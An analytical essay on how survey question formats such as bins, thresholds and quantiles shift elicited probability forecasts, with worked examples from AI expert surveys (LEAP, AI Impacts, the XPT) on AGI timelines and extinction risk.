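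Leemann and colleagues copied this way of showing the numbers and collecting the answers, but their constant-sum question, Bins and Balls, did less well. Its total divergence was 0.91, compared with 0.65 for a quantile question asking for the 25, 50 and 75% points. When they fitted a separate curve to each person's answers, the order reversed, with a median divergence of 0.30 for Bins and Balls and 0.48 for the quantile question. Individual errors in opposite directions cancel in a group average, so a format can be worse for individuals but better for the group. The best format may therefore differ between surveys that publish only a combined forecast and surveys that study individual experts.

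In the same analysis of individuals, the median divergence was 0.92 for the wide thresholds and 0.93 for the narrow ones, about three times the figure for Bins and Balls. But Leemann and colleagues had to exclude people whose answers no sensible curve could fit, which may have removed more people from some formats than from others.

The quantile question in their experiment included an extra step that may help with threshold questions too. After giving three vote shares, people saw the four ranges these created, were asked whether the result was equally likely to fall in each, and could then change their answers. In one asymmetric condition, the divergence was 0.13 for the group with this step and 0.98 for a group without it. In a symmetric condition, it was 0.01 with the step and 0.07 without it.

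A threshold survey could similarly show experts the probability their answers imply for each period. The election experiment suggests that such feedback can help a lot, but nobody seems to have tested it with threshold questions.

Household surveys add evidence that question format changes people's answers, but they don't show which answers are better. *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* compared bins with scenario-based questions in a large survey of American households. The same people gave different distributions for inflation in the two formats. The difference for unemployment was smaller but still noticeable, and it varied with respondents' social and demographic characteristics. The paper interprets the gap in inflation forecasts as a sign that bins influence the answers, as Becker and colleagues had found by moving the bin boundaries.

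*Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* (2025) describes a method in which respondents specify a curve directly. The method gave higher average inflation forecasts and much smaller standard deviations, and the distributions agreed better with people's single forecasts. This agreement suggests that people meant what they entered, but it doesn't show that their inflation forecasts were accurate.

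### Time, dropout and errors

Respondents in the election experiment finished faster with separate thresholds than with bins, but there were fewer thresholds than bins. The median time for the whole survey was 149 seconds with the wide thresholds, 157 with the narrow ones, 170 with the Manski question, 199 with Bins and Balls and 200 with the quantile question. In the survey about Trump, the median was 106 seconds with the wide thresholds, about 109 with the narrow ones and 155 with Bins and Balls.

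People took about 40 to 50 seconds longer to answer the constant-sum question in both surveys, but the differences among the five formats weren't statistically significant in either one (*p* = 0.47 and 0.18). The surveys also compared 12 bins with only two thresholds, so they provide little evidence about a survey in which both formats cover the same dates. Answering 11 thresholds might not take less time than filling in 12 bins.

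There is even less evidence on dropout. Leemann and colleagues don't report it, but their appendix gives the number of people in each group before the attention checks. Across the four conditions, 582 people answered with Bins and Balls, and an average of about 609 answered with each threshold version. If the survey software assigned people evenly, slightly more may have dropped out of Bins and Balls, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

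In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and de Haan compared tools for entering a whole distribution and found that Click-and-Drag was the fastest and most accurate and had the lowest dropout rate. Participants described it as more intuitive and less frustrating than the alternatives. When the tools were used to collect people's own predictions of temperatures in New York City in 2022 and 2042, Click-and-Drag gave smoother distributions with fewer odd spikes. This may mean that people made fewer entry mistakes, but smoother forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate, and the 2042 predictions can't yet be scored.

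Counting errors is a poor way to compare formats, because requiring answers to add up to a fixed total can hide confusion that quantile or threshold answers would reveal. The higher error rate that Zhu and colleagues noticed with quantile questions could therefore mean that these questions confuse people more, that they make confusion easier to detect, or both.

The table lists the main comparisons. Where it gives no number of respondents or size of effect, the result supports only a direction.

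| Study | Formats | Respondents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leemann and colleagues | 12-bin constant-sum question; two fixed thresholds | About 3,600 online workers across five formats | Total divergence from the correct distribution (lower is better) | 0.91 for bins; 1.31 and 1.48 for thresholds |
| Leemann and colleagues | Two thresholds chosen by the respondent | Same experiment | Same | 0.28 |
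| Abbas and colleagues | Cumulative probabilities at fixed values; quantiles | Participants in one experiment | Monotonicity, accuracy and precision | Slightly better with fixed values |
| Zhu and colleagues | Five-bin constant-sum question; five quantiles | 1,147 people recruited online | Correlation of a person's accuracy between surveys | .26 for bins; .58 for quantiles |
| Zhu and colleagues | Same | Same | Variation in accuracy explained by other surveys | 17% for bins; 66% for quantiles |
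| Haran and colleagues | Probabilities for all intervals; direct 90% ranges | Participants in three experiments | How often the range contained the answer | More often with all intervals |
| Goldstein and Rothschild | Balls in bins; direct questions about statistics | Members of the public | Accuracy against a known distribution | Much better with balls in bins |
| *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* | Bins; scenario questions | Large sample of US households | Difference between the same person's answers | Clear for inflation; smaller for unemployment |

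## What formats AI surveys use and how they change the reported forecast

Most of those experiments asked about vote shares, inflation or exchange rates, but surveys of AI experts use the same formats. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses constant-sum, threshold and quantile questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave half of its respondents threshold questions and the other half quantile questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had 272 experts divide 100% among levels of harm. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

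| Survey | Forecast | Format | Published summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | AI's impact on society by 2040 | Constant-sum | Mean |
| LEAP | Slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Constant-sum, for shares of panelists | Mean |
| LEAP | AI solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Thresholds (2027, 2030, 2040) | Median |
| LEAP | Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | Quantiles (25, 50, 75%) | Median |
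| LEAP | Arrival of AGI | Probability before 2100, then quantiles | Median |
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines outperforming people at every task | Thresholds or quantiles, assigned at random | Mean of fitted curves |
| Delphi study | Harm from each of 24 AI risks | Constant-sum | Mean |

### Results from the constant-sum questions

LEAP's impact question uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("century"), agriculture is at level 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans is at level 10 ("epoch"). Panelists divide 100% among the levels that AI might reach by 2040. These were the average answers in April and May 2026, with the first row calculated as the remainder:

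| Level by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | 11% | 8.5% |

Adding the probabilities from the bottom of the table upward gives threshold probabilities. The experts put 70% on AI reaching at least level 8, 35% on at least level 9 and 11% on level 10.

The panel had answered the same question in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. An expected level can be hard to interpret, but it has an exact meaning in terms of thresholds:

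expected level = lowest level + sum of the probabilities of reaching each higher level

The experts' rise of 0.20 therefore means their probabilities of reaching the various levels rose by a total of 20 percentage points. It doesn't show which levels became more likely, and it treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture. It also hides that 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

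In the Delphi study, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no further AI-specific safeguards, and again assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Each expert judged only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

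Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. On average, the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing such harm without further safeguards and a 12% chance with them. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimate without further safeguards was at least 10%.

These levels don't cover every outcome, as the bins of a constant-sum question should. The "severe" level covered losses of $100 million to $10 billion, and the "catastrophic" level began at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues had raised the catastrophic threshold after pilot tests because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but this left a loss of $50 billion outside every level. An expert who thinks such a loss likely has to assign its probability to the level above or below, and the answers will still total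 100%. An equal split across the five levels puts 20% on catastrophe, so partition dependence could also have raised the averages. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts provides the best-documented case of question format changing an AI forecast. It calls its threshold questions "fixed-years" and its quantile questions "fixed-probabilities". According to its *FAQ*, each respondent is randomly assigned one format for the whole survey, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the format.

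Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers from the 2023 survey. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These are the median answers:

| Years after the survey | Fixed-years group | Fixed-probabilities group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | | 10% |
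| 10 | 10% | |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | |
| 50 | | 90% |

The threshold questions produced later forecasts. At 20 years, the one point where the table has a figure for both groups, the median chance was 30% with thresholds and 50% with quantiles. The threshold group's forecast reached 10% at 10 years instead of 5, and 50% at 40 years instead of 20. The exact doubling is probably due to round numbers, but a gap of about 20 years in the median date is large.

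The two formats differed by 20 years within one survey, which is about as much as the published forecast has changed since AI Impacts began its surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the 50% dates as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one, a change of 19 years. (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2023 survey, describes the 2023 date as 13 years earlier than the 2022 date, which would make the 2022 date 2060.) The comparison is only approximate because the published dates aren't medians of raw answers.

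The gap also appears for a more concrete and nearer milestone. When AI Impacts asked about automating the job of a retail salesperson, the median answer to the threshold question for 2043 was 50%. But about 85% of the people who answered the quantile question gave 2043 or an earlier year as their 50% date.

Grace and colleagues had found inconsistent answers to the fixed-years and quantile formats in 2016. Adamczewski described the later dates from fixed-years questions as a systematic effect known from earlier analyses of the surveys. Nobody knows why it happens. The lack of a "never" option in quantile questions could explain part of the gap, but no experiment has isolated the effect of that omission.

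Threshold questions can miss part of a forecast if the last threshold is too early, as happened with a second milestone, the "full automation of labor". This milestone requires that machines be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The quantile group's median dates were 40 years for a 10% chance, 70 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. The threshold group's median probabilities were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. The threshold group therefore reached 10% ten years later than the quantile group. Its 50% date is unknown because the last threshold was 50 years.

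No study has shown whether quantile questions or threshold questions give more accurate forecasts. AI Impacts uses both and combines the results, so it doesn't rely entirely on one framing, but the combined forecast may be less accurate than one of them alone. For example, if the quantile questions gave the true 50% date, averaging the two dates would only halve the error of the threshold questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

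The latest AI Impacts survey was published in September 2026, but its 1,580 respondents, all researchers who had published in leading AI venues, answered in December 2024. Portfolio reports that they estimated the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%. In the earlier surveys, only half of the respondents did this, and the published date also depended on the other half's threshold answers. The difference matters when comparing the new date of 2042 with another survey's, because a survey that used only thresholds could give a later date even if its experts held identical views.

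The wording of the milestone can matter even more than the format. In the latest survey, the 50% date was 2042 for automating all tasks and 2098 for automating all occupations, a gap of 56 years. In 2023 the gap was 69 years, from 2047 to 2116. Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two framings of nearly the same question, although the questions differed in other ways too. For instance, people asked about all occupations had first considered several particular jobs. Of the seven articles Adamczewski found that reported either 2023 result, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

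### How fitted curves and averages affect the result

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers and then averages the curves' probabilities for each year. It needs the curves to combine the threshold and quantile groups, which were asked about different points on the distribution. It also needs them to compare surveys, because "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each survey.

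A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a respondent's three answers but usually not the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve raised this to 99.98%. This happened partly because the fitting method minimised squared differences in probability, which penalised a change from 90% to nearly 100% no more than a change from 50% to nearly 60%.

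Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three answers. This barely changed the combined forecast, although it corrected some badly distorted individual forecasts. The gap between the formats is already present in the raw answers, so the curve fitting didn't create it. The choice between a mean and a median had a much larger effect on the published curve than the fitting method did.

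| Milestones included | Curves and averaging | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally weighted | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for occupations is Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2116 that AI Impacts published.)

The date of 2843 is almost entirely a product of the method. The last threshold question about occupations was for 50 years after the survey. By 2500, most of the fitted curves are close to 100%, but a minority remain low and lower the mean. The median is unaffected by how low those curves are, which is one reason the last row reaches 80% so much sooner. In all the cases that Adamczewski plotted, the median gave lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years, so using the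 median made the combined forecast look more certain.

The same pooling makes experts seem to disagree more than they do. In the combined curves for tasks and occupations, the middle half of experts gave automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but Adamczewski notes that some of it exists because the experts received different questions. They might have agreed more closely if everyone had answered in one format.

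### Why the format limits the choice of average

As with Metaculus's question groups, the medians of constant-sum answers need not total 100%. They can fall far short if, for example, three experts divide 100% among three periods and each thinks a different period is by far the most likely.

| | First period | Second period | Third period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
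| Expert B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Expert C | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median of each bin | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Bins implied by median thresholds | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Mean of each bin | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

Suppose three experts divide 100% among three successive bins. Expert A gives 80, 10 and 10%, expert B gives 10, 80 and 10%, and expert C gives 10, 10 and 80%. The median for every bin is 10%, so the medians sum to only 30%. In threshold form, the same experts give 80, 10 and 10% for arrival by the end of the first period, and 90, 90 and 20% for arrival by the end of the second. The medians are 10% and 90%, which imply bins of 10, 80 and 10%. This is a valid distribution, but it is identical to expert B's forecast and suggests that the experts agree on the second period, when only B favors it.

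Means avoid both problems, and they give the same result in either format. If *F*ₖ is an expert's cumulative probability at the end of period *k* and *p*ₖ is the probability for that period,

mean of *p*ₖ = mean of (*F*ₖ − *F*ₖ₋₁) = mean of *F*ₖ − mean of *F*ₖ₋₁

An analyst can therefore average before or after converting. Murphy and colleagues report means for LEAP's two constant-sum questions so that the total stays at 100%, and medians for most of the other questions.

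Published results in different formats can also disagree because one survey reports the mean and another the median. Even if people gave perfectly matching answers, the mean of constant-sum answers could differ greatly from the median of threshold answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the same threshold answers about the chance of automating all occupations within 20 years had a median of 2% and a mean of 12.3%. A fair comparison of formats has to use the mean for both or the median for both.

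Quantile questions have the opposite problem, because a few huge answers can distort the mean date. When asked how many years it would take for the chance of automating all occupations to reach 50%, respondents gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years. Some may have entered an enormous number to mean "never". A few such answers don't distort the median, and taking the median of the dates gives the same combined curve as taking the median of the probabilities.

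Some statisticians prefer to average odds geometrically, since this gives more weight to the difference between a small probability and a tiny one. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the first forecast were 0.1% instead, the results would be 5.05% and 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric result 0% if nobody has answered 100%, and many respondents in the AI Impacts surveys gave one of those answers. Adamczewski could make the method work only by capping extreme answers, and the result depended heavily on the cap.

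An average forecast doesn't show how much experts differ. In 2025, the median expert in LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and a quarter gave less than 30%. Across the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the total variation to differences between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty.

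### LEAP's two-step AGI question

LEAP's question about AGI combines a threshold with quantiles. The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists was 80%, and their median date, if that happens, was 2050. A forecaster who gave both answers would be assigning a 40% chance to this happening by 2050.

In constant-sum form, a forecaster whose 25% and 75% dates also matched the experts' medians would put 20% on each of five outcomes: arrival by 2039, in 2040–2050, in 2051–2065, in 2066–2099, and in 2100 or later or never. This looks much less like a forecast of AGI in 2050. But the Forecasting Research Institute's heading for the result refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and the condition appears only in the text below it.

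For a whole panel, multiplying the medians can give the wrong answer. Suppose three experts give the following forecasts:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Expert C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

The medians for the two steps are 80% and 50%, as in LEAP, but the median chance by 2050 is 27%, not the 40% obtained by multiplying those medians. To get the panel's overall median, an analyst has to multiply each expert's answers together and then take the median of the results.

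The conditional median also counts a date from an expert who sees a 5% chance of AGI before 2100 as much as a date from one who sees a 95% chance. A direct threshold question about 2050 would combine an expert's beliefs about whether and when AGI will arrive into one number, but the two-step version shows whether a low probability for 2050 comes from doubt about AGI itself or from an expectation that it will take longer.

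### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The averages were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for moderate. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected to the scenarios and to asking for percentages of panelists.

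The slow scenario already included a lot of progress. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could load and unload a dishwasher. Bouchard regarded this as close to AGI, if not AGI itself, and argued that calling it "slow" could anchor respondents to high expectations. Bouchard thought a scenario in which progress stalled or was modest would have been a better lowest option.

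One of the report's authors replied on the same forum that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that the panelists could understand this. The author added that the question was meant to be short and that LEAP's impact scale covered a wider range of outcomes. Some people also thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The three options are logically complete, since someone who expects no progress can still choose "slow" as the closest match. But the options can still affect the answers, because partition dependence occurs even with complete sets of bins. The lowest option is also wide, so an expert who expects AI to stall and one who expects the slow scenario to come true give the same answer, which hides a difference many readers would care about. Murphy and colleagues' original summary described "slow" as a plateau near current abilities, which fits the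 first expert's view better than the second's.

Nobody seems to have tested a version with an extra option for stagnation, so the size of any distortion is unknown. Bouchard's description of the slow scenario as near-AGI looks less persuasive for software than it did in 2025. In May 2026, METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people just over three hours. METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs, though, and the scenario required success on only about half of eight-hour freelance jobs.

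The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that LEAP asked for shares of panelists but the paper reported them as the probabilities of the scenarios. Bouchard compared this to mistaking a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote for a 55% chance that the candidate will win. Another forum user, titotal, took up the objection and helped persuade the institute.

The relationship between the two numbers is simple to write down. Let *p* be an expert's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and *b* the share who would choose it if progress were not rapid. Then

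expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If the panel always agrees on the right answer, *a* is 100% and *b* is 0%, so the expected share equals the probability of rapid progress. An expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress would then answer 23%. An expert who sees only a 10% chance would also answer 23% if they expect 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 15% to choose it when progress is slower (10% × 95% + 90% × 15% = 23%). The first expert expects the share to be either 0% or 100%, with 23% as the average, so if asked for the most likely share, they should answer 0%.

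The author who replied to Bouchard defended the method as a way to score forecasts about something with no objective measure. In 2030, people may disagree about whether progress was slow or rapid, but the institute can count the panelists' votes and reward those who predicted them well. The author said the paper should have made this clearer.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The earlier text said that the average expert gave that scenario a 23% chance. The new wording matches the survey question, but it can't show whether respondents were predicting votes or estimating the scenario's probability. Requiring answers to total 100% doesn't settle this, because vote shares and probabilities both add up to 100%.

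LEAP's later AGI question also leaves the decision to the panel, but avoids this confusion by asking for the probability of a yes-or-no event, that more than half of the panelists will agree. The expert's answer can still differ from their own probability of AGI if they doubt the panel's judgment.

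## Whether a difference persists for rare and distant events

Forecasting tournaments mostly ask about events that are neither very unlikely nor far off. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a tournament with 398 questions, each with two to five mutually exclusive outcomes whose probabilities had to total 100%. The questions ran for two weeks to eight months, averaging 87 days. Surveys about AI sometimes ask for the chance of human extinction by 2100, which most people think is improbable and which is decades away.

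Small probabilities and long waits are separate problems. An American's chance of dying in a flood in a given year is about 1 in 8 million, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, but a forecast of it can be scored at the end of that year. A 40% chance of AGI by 2050 isn't small, but nobody can score that forecast for a quarter of a century. One format's advantage might therefore persist for rare events but not for distant ones, or the reverse.

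### What the linear model predicts for a small probability

In the linear model of partition dependence, λ is the weight that a person gives to an equal split over the outcomes instead of to their own belief. A separate yes/no question has two outcomes, so the equal split gives each of them 50%. For someone who believes that an event has a 2% chance and has a λ of 0.2, the separate question produces

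0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6%

If the same event is one of five bins, its equal share is 20% and the answer is 5.6%. With ten bins, its equal share is 10% and the answer falls to 3.6%.

| How the event appears | Equal share | Belief 2%, λ = 0.2 | Belief 0.1%, λ = 0.2 | Belief 2%, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate yes/no question | 50% | 11.6% | 10.1% | 4.4% |
| One of five bins | 20% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
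| One of ten bins | 10% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

All of these answers are too high, and the answers to the separate question are the least accurate. They also hide differences between people. One person in the table thinks the event is 20 times as likely as another does, but with a λ of 0.2 their answers to the separate question are 11.6% and 10.1%.

The order reverses for an unlikely period in the middle of the scale. Suppose an expert believes there is a 50% chance of a milestone by the end of 2035 and a 52% chance by the end of 2040, leaving 2% for the years between. With a λ of 0.2, the threshold answers are 50% and 51.6%, which leaves 1.6% for those years because the pull towards 50% cancels out when one answer is subtracted from the other. As one of five bins in a constant-sum question, the same period would get 5.6%. Under this model, threshold questions should overstate the two ends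 of a distribution and slightly understate unlikely periods inside it.

These figures are predictions, and no published experiment seems to have tested them by asking people about the same rare outcome in both formats. The election experiment by Leemann and colleagues comes closest. In one condition, the true chance of a vote share below 40% was about 1%, but the fitted curves put it at about 17% with wide thresholds and about 4% with 12 bins. The model correctly predicts a lower figure with bins but underestimates the drop. The 17% implies a λ of about 0.33, which should have given about 9% in the bins version, since three of the 12 bins lay below 40%.

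In the inflation survey by Becker and colleagues, people also assigned less probability to deflation than the linear model predicts. The model may therefore exaggerate how much a constant-sum question inflates the probabilities of rare outcomes. If so, the real gap between the formats is wider than the table shows.

### Whole percentages and exact zeros

Rounding can work against this upward pull. The experiment in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) required participants to enter each probability as an integer between 0 and 100. Someone who believes that an event has a 0.1% chance must then enter either 0% or 1%, and 1% is ten times too high. The instructions can affect which they choose. Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that 0% meant certainty that something would never occur. If only whole numbers are allowed, a person who takes that literally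 has to enter 1%.

The scoring rule can also influence whether a respondent enters 0 or 1%. If the true chance is 0.1%, entering 0 makes the expected Brier score 0.000001 worse than entering 0.1% would, while entering 1% makes it 0.000081 worse, so 0 is the better answer of the two. Under the logarithmic score, 0 is the worst possible answer because the penalty is infinite if the event happens.

Paying participants is unlikely to make them more careful about rare events. In the integer experiment, a computer drew a number from 0 to 100. If the number was at least as high as the participant's answer, the participant had that percent chance of winning $6. If it was lower, the participant won $6 if the event happened. Honesty is the best strategy, but a participant who enters 1% for a 0.1% event loses, on average, only about a fortieth of a cent.

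In a constant-sum question, respondents can see that rounding one bin up takes points from the others. Suppose eight of ten bins should each get 0.1%. Entering 1% in all eight takes 8 points from the two likely bins instead of the correct 0.8, and a respondent who fills in the likely bins first may reach 100 before getting to the rest. With separate threshold questions, rounding up one answer doesn't take points from another. Entering whole percentages might therefore push constant-sum answers towards zero while leaving threshold answers too high, although nobody seems to have measured this.

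People also enter exact zeros when they don't have to. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They answered threshold questions about the likelihood of human extinction by various dates up to 2100 (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) counted the zeros for 2100, then converted the other forecasts into annual risks and measured their spread.

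| Cause of extinction | Forecasts of exactly 0 | Zeros from superforecasters | 95th percentile divided by 5th, without zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 5 of 157 (3.2%) | 5 | 67,600 |
| AI | 7 of 163 (4.3%) | 6 | 489,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 of 161 (6.2%) | 8 | 5,760 |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 9 of 159 (5.7%) | 6 | 66,500 |

These zeros can't be explained by an answer box that accepted only whole percentages, because the lowest AI forecast above zero works out to about 1 in 100 billion for the whole period. Grilo supposes that the forecasters who entered 0 meant "astronomically low", and left them out of the averages. That is a reasonable guess, but it replaces their answers with an interpretation. Most of the zeros came from superforecasters, so experience with probabilities doesn't prevent people from entering 0.

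The spread in forecasts matters for any comparison of formats that uses means, the usual average for constant-sum answers. For the annual risk of extinction from AI, the mean was 0.120%, about nine times the median of 0.0129%, so it mostly reflected the highest forecasts. Two randomly assigned groups could have quite different means for a rare outcome because one included a few more people with high forecasts.

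### Percentages against "1 in X"

The largest known effect of question design on a forecast of a rare event comes from the public survey that accompanied the XPT. The institute's 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, describes the survey of 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. (The superforecasters' medians were 1% and 0.38%, and the experts' were 6% and 3%.)

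In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates by filling in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These estimates are lower than the percentage answers by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

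This comparison tests the response scale. Both versions asked separately about the same yes/no event, and neither asked people to divide 100% among outcomes, so the result isn't evidence for either constant-sum or threshold questions. It does show that a small percentage from the public may mean little. A scale of whole percentages has only four values between 0 and 5. On the 1-in-X scale, adding a zero makes the risk ten times smaller, and 1 in 10 million is as easy to type as 1 in 10,000.

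The follow-up changed both the answer format and the comparison events. People may have picked a place on the list of comparison events, much as respondents to an inflation survey are influenced by the bins. The median answer of 1 in 15 million is close to the chance of a newborn becoming president. A reader in the online discussion of the report proposed separating the effects of the two changes by giving some people the rare events as percentages and others a 1-in-X question with common events, such as a die landing on 5. No results from such an experiment seem to exist.

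Research on risk communication partly explains the difference. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a 5% chance as less likely or risky than "1 in 20 people". Someone trying to express a fixed level of worry would then give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format. This explains the direction of the difference, but hardly a factor of 750,000. The same article says expected frequencies may be more useful than percentages below 1%, where percentages need decimals, and warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. A survey could follow both recommendations by asking for the number of cases in a fixed total, such as 10 million.

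The percentage answers also test the linear model, and only one of the two medians fits it. Under the model, a person who thinks extinction is practically impossible and has a λ of 0.1 would answer 5%, which was the survey's median. The same person should also answer 5% for extinction caused by AI, but the median there was 2%. Percentage questions also don't give a stable figure from one sample to the next. In earlier work by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Americans' most common answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, and the median was about 15%.

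Experts might be less affected. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, argued that most of the tournament's experts had already thought their views through and that superforecasters are better at working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the institute tested only the public. An effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be a factor of 750.

After the tournament, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* listed better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among the institute's five topics for further research. In 2025 the institute still described methods for improving such forecasts as future work, and it doesn't seem to have published any results since.

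### When a later date gets a lower probability

A survey after the XPT produced a contradiction that a constant-sum question would have made impossible. It asked participants for the probability that "transformative AI" would arrive by 2070, defined as any scenario in which world output in some year exceeds 115% of its previous annual peak. It also asked whether output would grow that much in any year by 2100. The defined event is the same and the second deadline is 30 years later, so the second probability can't be lower. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports these medians:

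| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts (58) | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts (23) | 15% | 5% |

All three groups gave the later date the lower probability. The description evidently mattered more than the extra 30 years, which fits support theory, since a named cause makes the growth easier to imagine than a statistic alone does. The superforecasters' answers changed much less when the description stayed the same. Their median for growth by 2100 had been 2.75% in the tournament.

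A constant-sum question with the bins "by 2070", "2071–2100" and "after 2100 or never" would have prevented the reversal, but two threshold questions with identical wording on one screen probably would have too. Even if the answers were coherent, they would still depend on whether the survey described the event as transformative AI or economic growth.

### Scoring rare events

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1%. A forecast of 1% is ten times too high, but compared with a correct forecast it costs only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 in expected Brier score. The expected cost in logarithmic score is

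0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0067

An error this small is practically undetectable among ordinary questions. If the paired differences between two formats have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, detecting an average difference of 0.000081 in Brier score would take about 48 million independent comparisons.

A set of only rare events would be more informative. A thousand independent questions with a 0.1% chance each would yield one event on average, with a 37% chance of yielding none. Even a set with no events would provide evidence. If 300 questions resolved without an event, an estimate of 1% would look too high, because 300 independent events with a 1% chance each would all fail to happen only about 5% of the time. Telling 0.1% from 0.01% this way takes about 3,000 questions. Human extinction is only one question, and if it happened, nobody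 would be alive to score the forecasts.

At 2% the difficulty is much smaller. If people behaved as the linear model predicts with a λ of 0.2, the separate question's answer of 11.6% would add 0.0092 to the expected Brier score, and the five-bin answer of 5.6% would add 0.0013. On 100 independent questions, the separate format could score better only if at least nine of the events happened, when the expected number is two. Questions that resolve within months can therefore test the model's prediction for moderately rare events. No realistic set of questions can test whether the prediction still holds at 0.1% or 1 in a million.

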